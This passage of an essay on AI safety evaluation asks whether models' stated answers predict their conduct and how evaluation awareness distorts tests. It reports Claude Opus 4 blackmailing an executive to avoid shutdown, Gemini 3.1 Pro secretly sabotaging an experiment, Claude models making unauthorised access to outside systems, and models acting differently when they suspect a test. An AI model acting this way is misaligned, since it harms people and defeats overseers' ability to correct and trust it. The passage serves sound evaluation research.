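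That contrast is weaker than it looks, because a model can sincerely recommend thinking before acting as a general rule and still favour quick action in close cases, which are the ones this comparison selected. The middle of a seven-point scale also doesn't correspond to giving impulsive advice half the time. The self-ratings often failed to show which models were more impulsive, and this is a stronger finding because a difference in scales wouldn't affect the order. But with only 25 models and four traits, it is evidence only about these questionnaires.

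### When a stated answer is good evidence

Models' stated answers predicted their behaviour best when the question closely resembled the behaviour. For example, preferences between charities predicted advice about charities, and an intention about a specific act predicted that act better than a personality trait did. Stated answers were also more predictive when the behaviour varied little between conversations, and when models could say they had no clear preference.

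Questionnaires are a legitimate way to test whether a chatbot will give biased or cruel advice, because describing a situation and asking for advice is nearly the same as real use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat.

Descriptions also let testers cover thousands of situations and find the ones that deserve a closer look. If a model readily answers that it would hide a payment, testers have a reason to investigate. An answer that it wouldn't is much less informative, since models tend to deny conduct that sounds bad.

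Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest testing a questionnaire on models that researchers have trained to behave badly in a known way, to see whether it detects this behavior across different scaffolds and situations. If these models score the same as ordinary ones, a good score is no evidence that a model behaves well. Detecting the difference would be some evidence that the questionnaire is valid, though a model that hides its tendencies could still pass.

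### A staged scenario that the model takes for a test

Staging a situation brings the opposite risk, that the model treats it as hypothetical. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models in the role of an email agent at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from emails that an executive who is having an affair will shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. No model resorted to blackmail when it had neither a threat nor a conflicting goal.

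Even the blackmail evaluation was only partly staged. In an early demonstration, a Claude model operated a real desktop with a simulated email program. The main experiments instead supplied the emails as text and made blackmail seem the only way out, so a model might well suspect that it was being tested.

The researchers examined this by adding a notice to the prompt that told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. They then sorted 500 runs by what the model concluded in its written reasoning. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

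| What the model concluded | Runs | Share with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 107 | 55.1% |
| It is an evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 69 | not reported |

This comparison can't show whether believing the situation was real made the model more willing to blackmail, because the researchers didn't control which runs had that belief. Those runs may also have differed from the others in some other way that affected the result.

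Every run had the same prompt, so the scenario itself can't explain the gap. But the model's reasoning varies by chance from run to run, and an early difference could affect both the conclusion and the action. For example, if the reasoning focuses on how conveniently the affair came to light, the model may conclude that this is a test and also become more careful. Alternatively, a model that is already leaning towards blackmail could then describe the threat it faces as real. The written conclusion also may not match whatever guided the action, as Anthropic itself warns.

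The notice is different because the researchers chose to add it. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on whether it also had a conflicting goal. With it, the rate can't have exceeded 30%, even if every run without a conclusion ended in blackmail. Raising the possibility of a test therefore probably reduced the behaviour. This doesn't isolate the effect of the model's belief, because a prompt to stop and deliberate could make a model more careful for other reasons.

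### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Newer experiments have not reproduced the link between suspecting a test and behaving well. Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times each through a scenario in which a model objects to an experiment at an AI company. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its runs that the situation might be an evaluation, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The sample is far too small to show that suspicion made sabotage more likely, but there is no sign that it improved the model's behavior. Models from other companies each made such remarks in at most 2 of 20 runs.

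A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic cites evaluations in the system card (the document that reports a model's tests) for its model Claude Mythos 5 as evidence that models don't always write down everything they are thinking. Counting the remarks in which models voice this suspicion therefore gives a minimum for evaluation awareness, and the remarks themselves may be misleading.

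In 2026, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took such statements largely at face value. After a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

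In the investigation, unlike in the 2025 study, researchers edited the evidence in the record and then restarted the model partway through. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Because the researchers controlled what changed, these results are better evidence about causes than a comparison of runs sorted by the model's own remarks. They suggest that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation had little effect on its actions until real-world harm became undeniable.

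The method is also limited because the edited record still contained the model's earlier reasoning. A model that had called the environment a simulation many times may have continued partly for consistency. Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without that history were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

Not all models responded the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was included in the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. Its behaviour depended on what it thought it had permission to do. A test that measured only whether it thought the situation was real would have missed this.

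Anthropic also rebuilt the Claude Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do in a real one.

In the 2025 study, models behaved better when they called the situation a test, whereas here they called it a test before taking the harmful actions. The difference may depend on what purpose the model infers for the test. In a test of ethics, acting carefully looks good, while in a hacking exercise the task is to attack, and the attack is harmless if it is simulated. If so, testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse, or always behave better, outside tests.

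### Checks for a test of described situations

Suppose a designer wants to know whether an email agent would help an executive hide a payment from investors, and has written 200 short descriptions of such cases. Several easy checks would show how far the answers can be trusted.

| Check | Warning sign | Error it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the direct question too | The answers match although the condition should change them | Collapse |
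| Add a condition known to change the model's behaviour | The prediction moves too far or in the wrong direction | Overcorrection |
| Add a neutral condition | The prediction changes | Reacting to irrelevant details |
| Ask about capable AI agents in general | The answers fit the model's behaviour just as well | Substitution |
| Stage a sample of the cases | The model acts differently from its answers | Answers that don't carry over to conduct |

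To ask the question directly, the designer deletes the hypothetical wording and sends the executive's request with the same information. If the description adds only "if you were asked", the two answers should agree. If a model says it would refuse but then helps, it was more likely stating a policy than predicting its reply.

To choose answer-changing conditions, designers need to know what changes the model's behaviour. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to zero when researchers removed both the threat and the conflicting goal. If the model predicts that it would never blackmail in either version, it hasn't taken the condition into account. The same change is neutral for a newer model that doesn't blackmail in either version, so designers have to measure the effect again for each model, as Christian and Mazor did for blinded decisions.

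A neutral condition can be as simple as a different company name or day of the week. A yes/no prediction can't move very far, so the designer can instead ask how many times out of 100 the model would help.

The question about AI agents in general needs the same descriptions and answer format as the question about the model itself. The designer then compares both sets of answers with the staged results. If the general answers match those results equally well, the model's answers about itself may still be a rough guide to how such systems behave, but they can't show that this model is safer than its competitors.

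Staging is the most expensive check, so the choice of cases matters. Suppose the model says that it would refuse in 180 of the 200 cases and help in 20. Staging only the 20 suspicious cases would miss the more dangerous error, a false denial. The designer could instead pick 30 of the 180 denials at random and calculate

false-denial rate = (staged denials in which the model helps) ÷ (all staged denials)

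If the model helps in 6 of the 30, that 20% rate suggests about 36 false denials among the 180. The staged cases should run in new conversations so that the questionnaire can't influence the behaviour. They should also spread the relevant facts over emails and files, as in the founder's case, because stating the fraud in the first line would repeat the questionnaire's main fault.

The designer can make two versions of each staged case, one with stronger signs that it is real, and assign them to runs at random. A difference in behaviour would then be an effect of those signs. Sorting runs by the model's own remarks can't establish this. If there is no difference, either the model behaves the same in tests and in real use or the signs weren't convincing enough.

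The strength of a clean result also depends on the number of runs. If the model helps in none of *n* independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a model that hides a payment one time in ten. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs.
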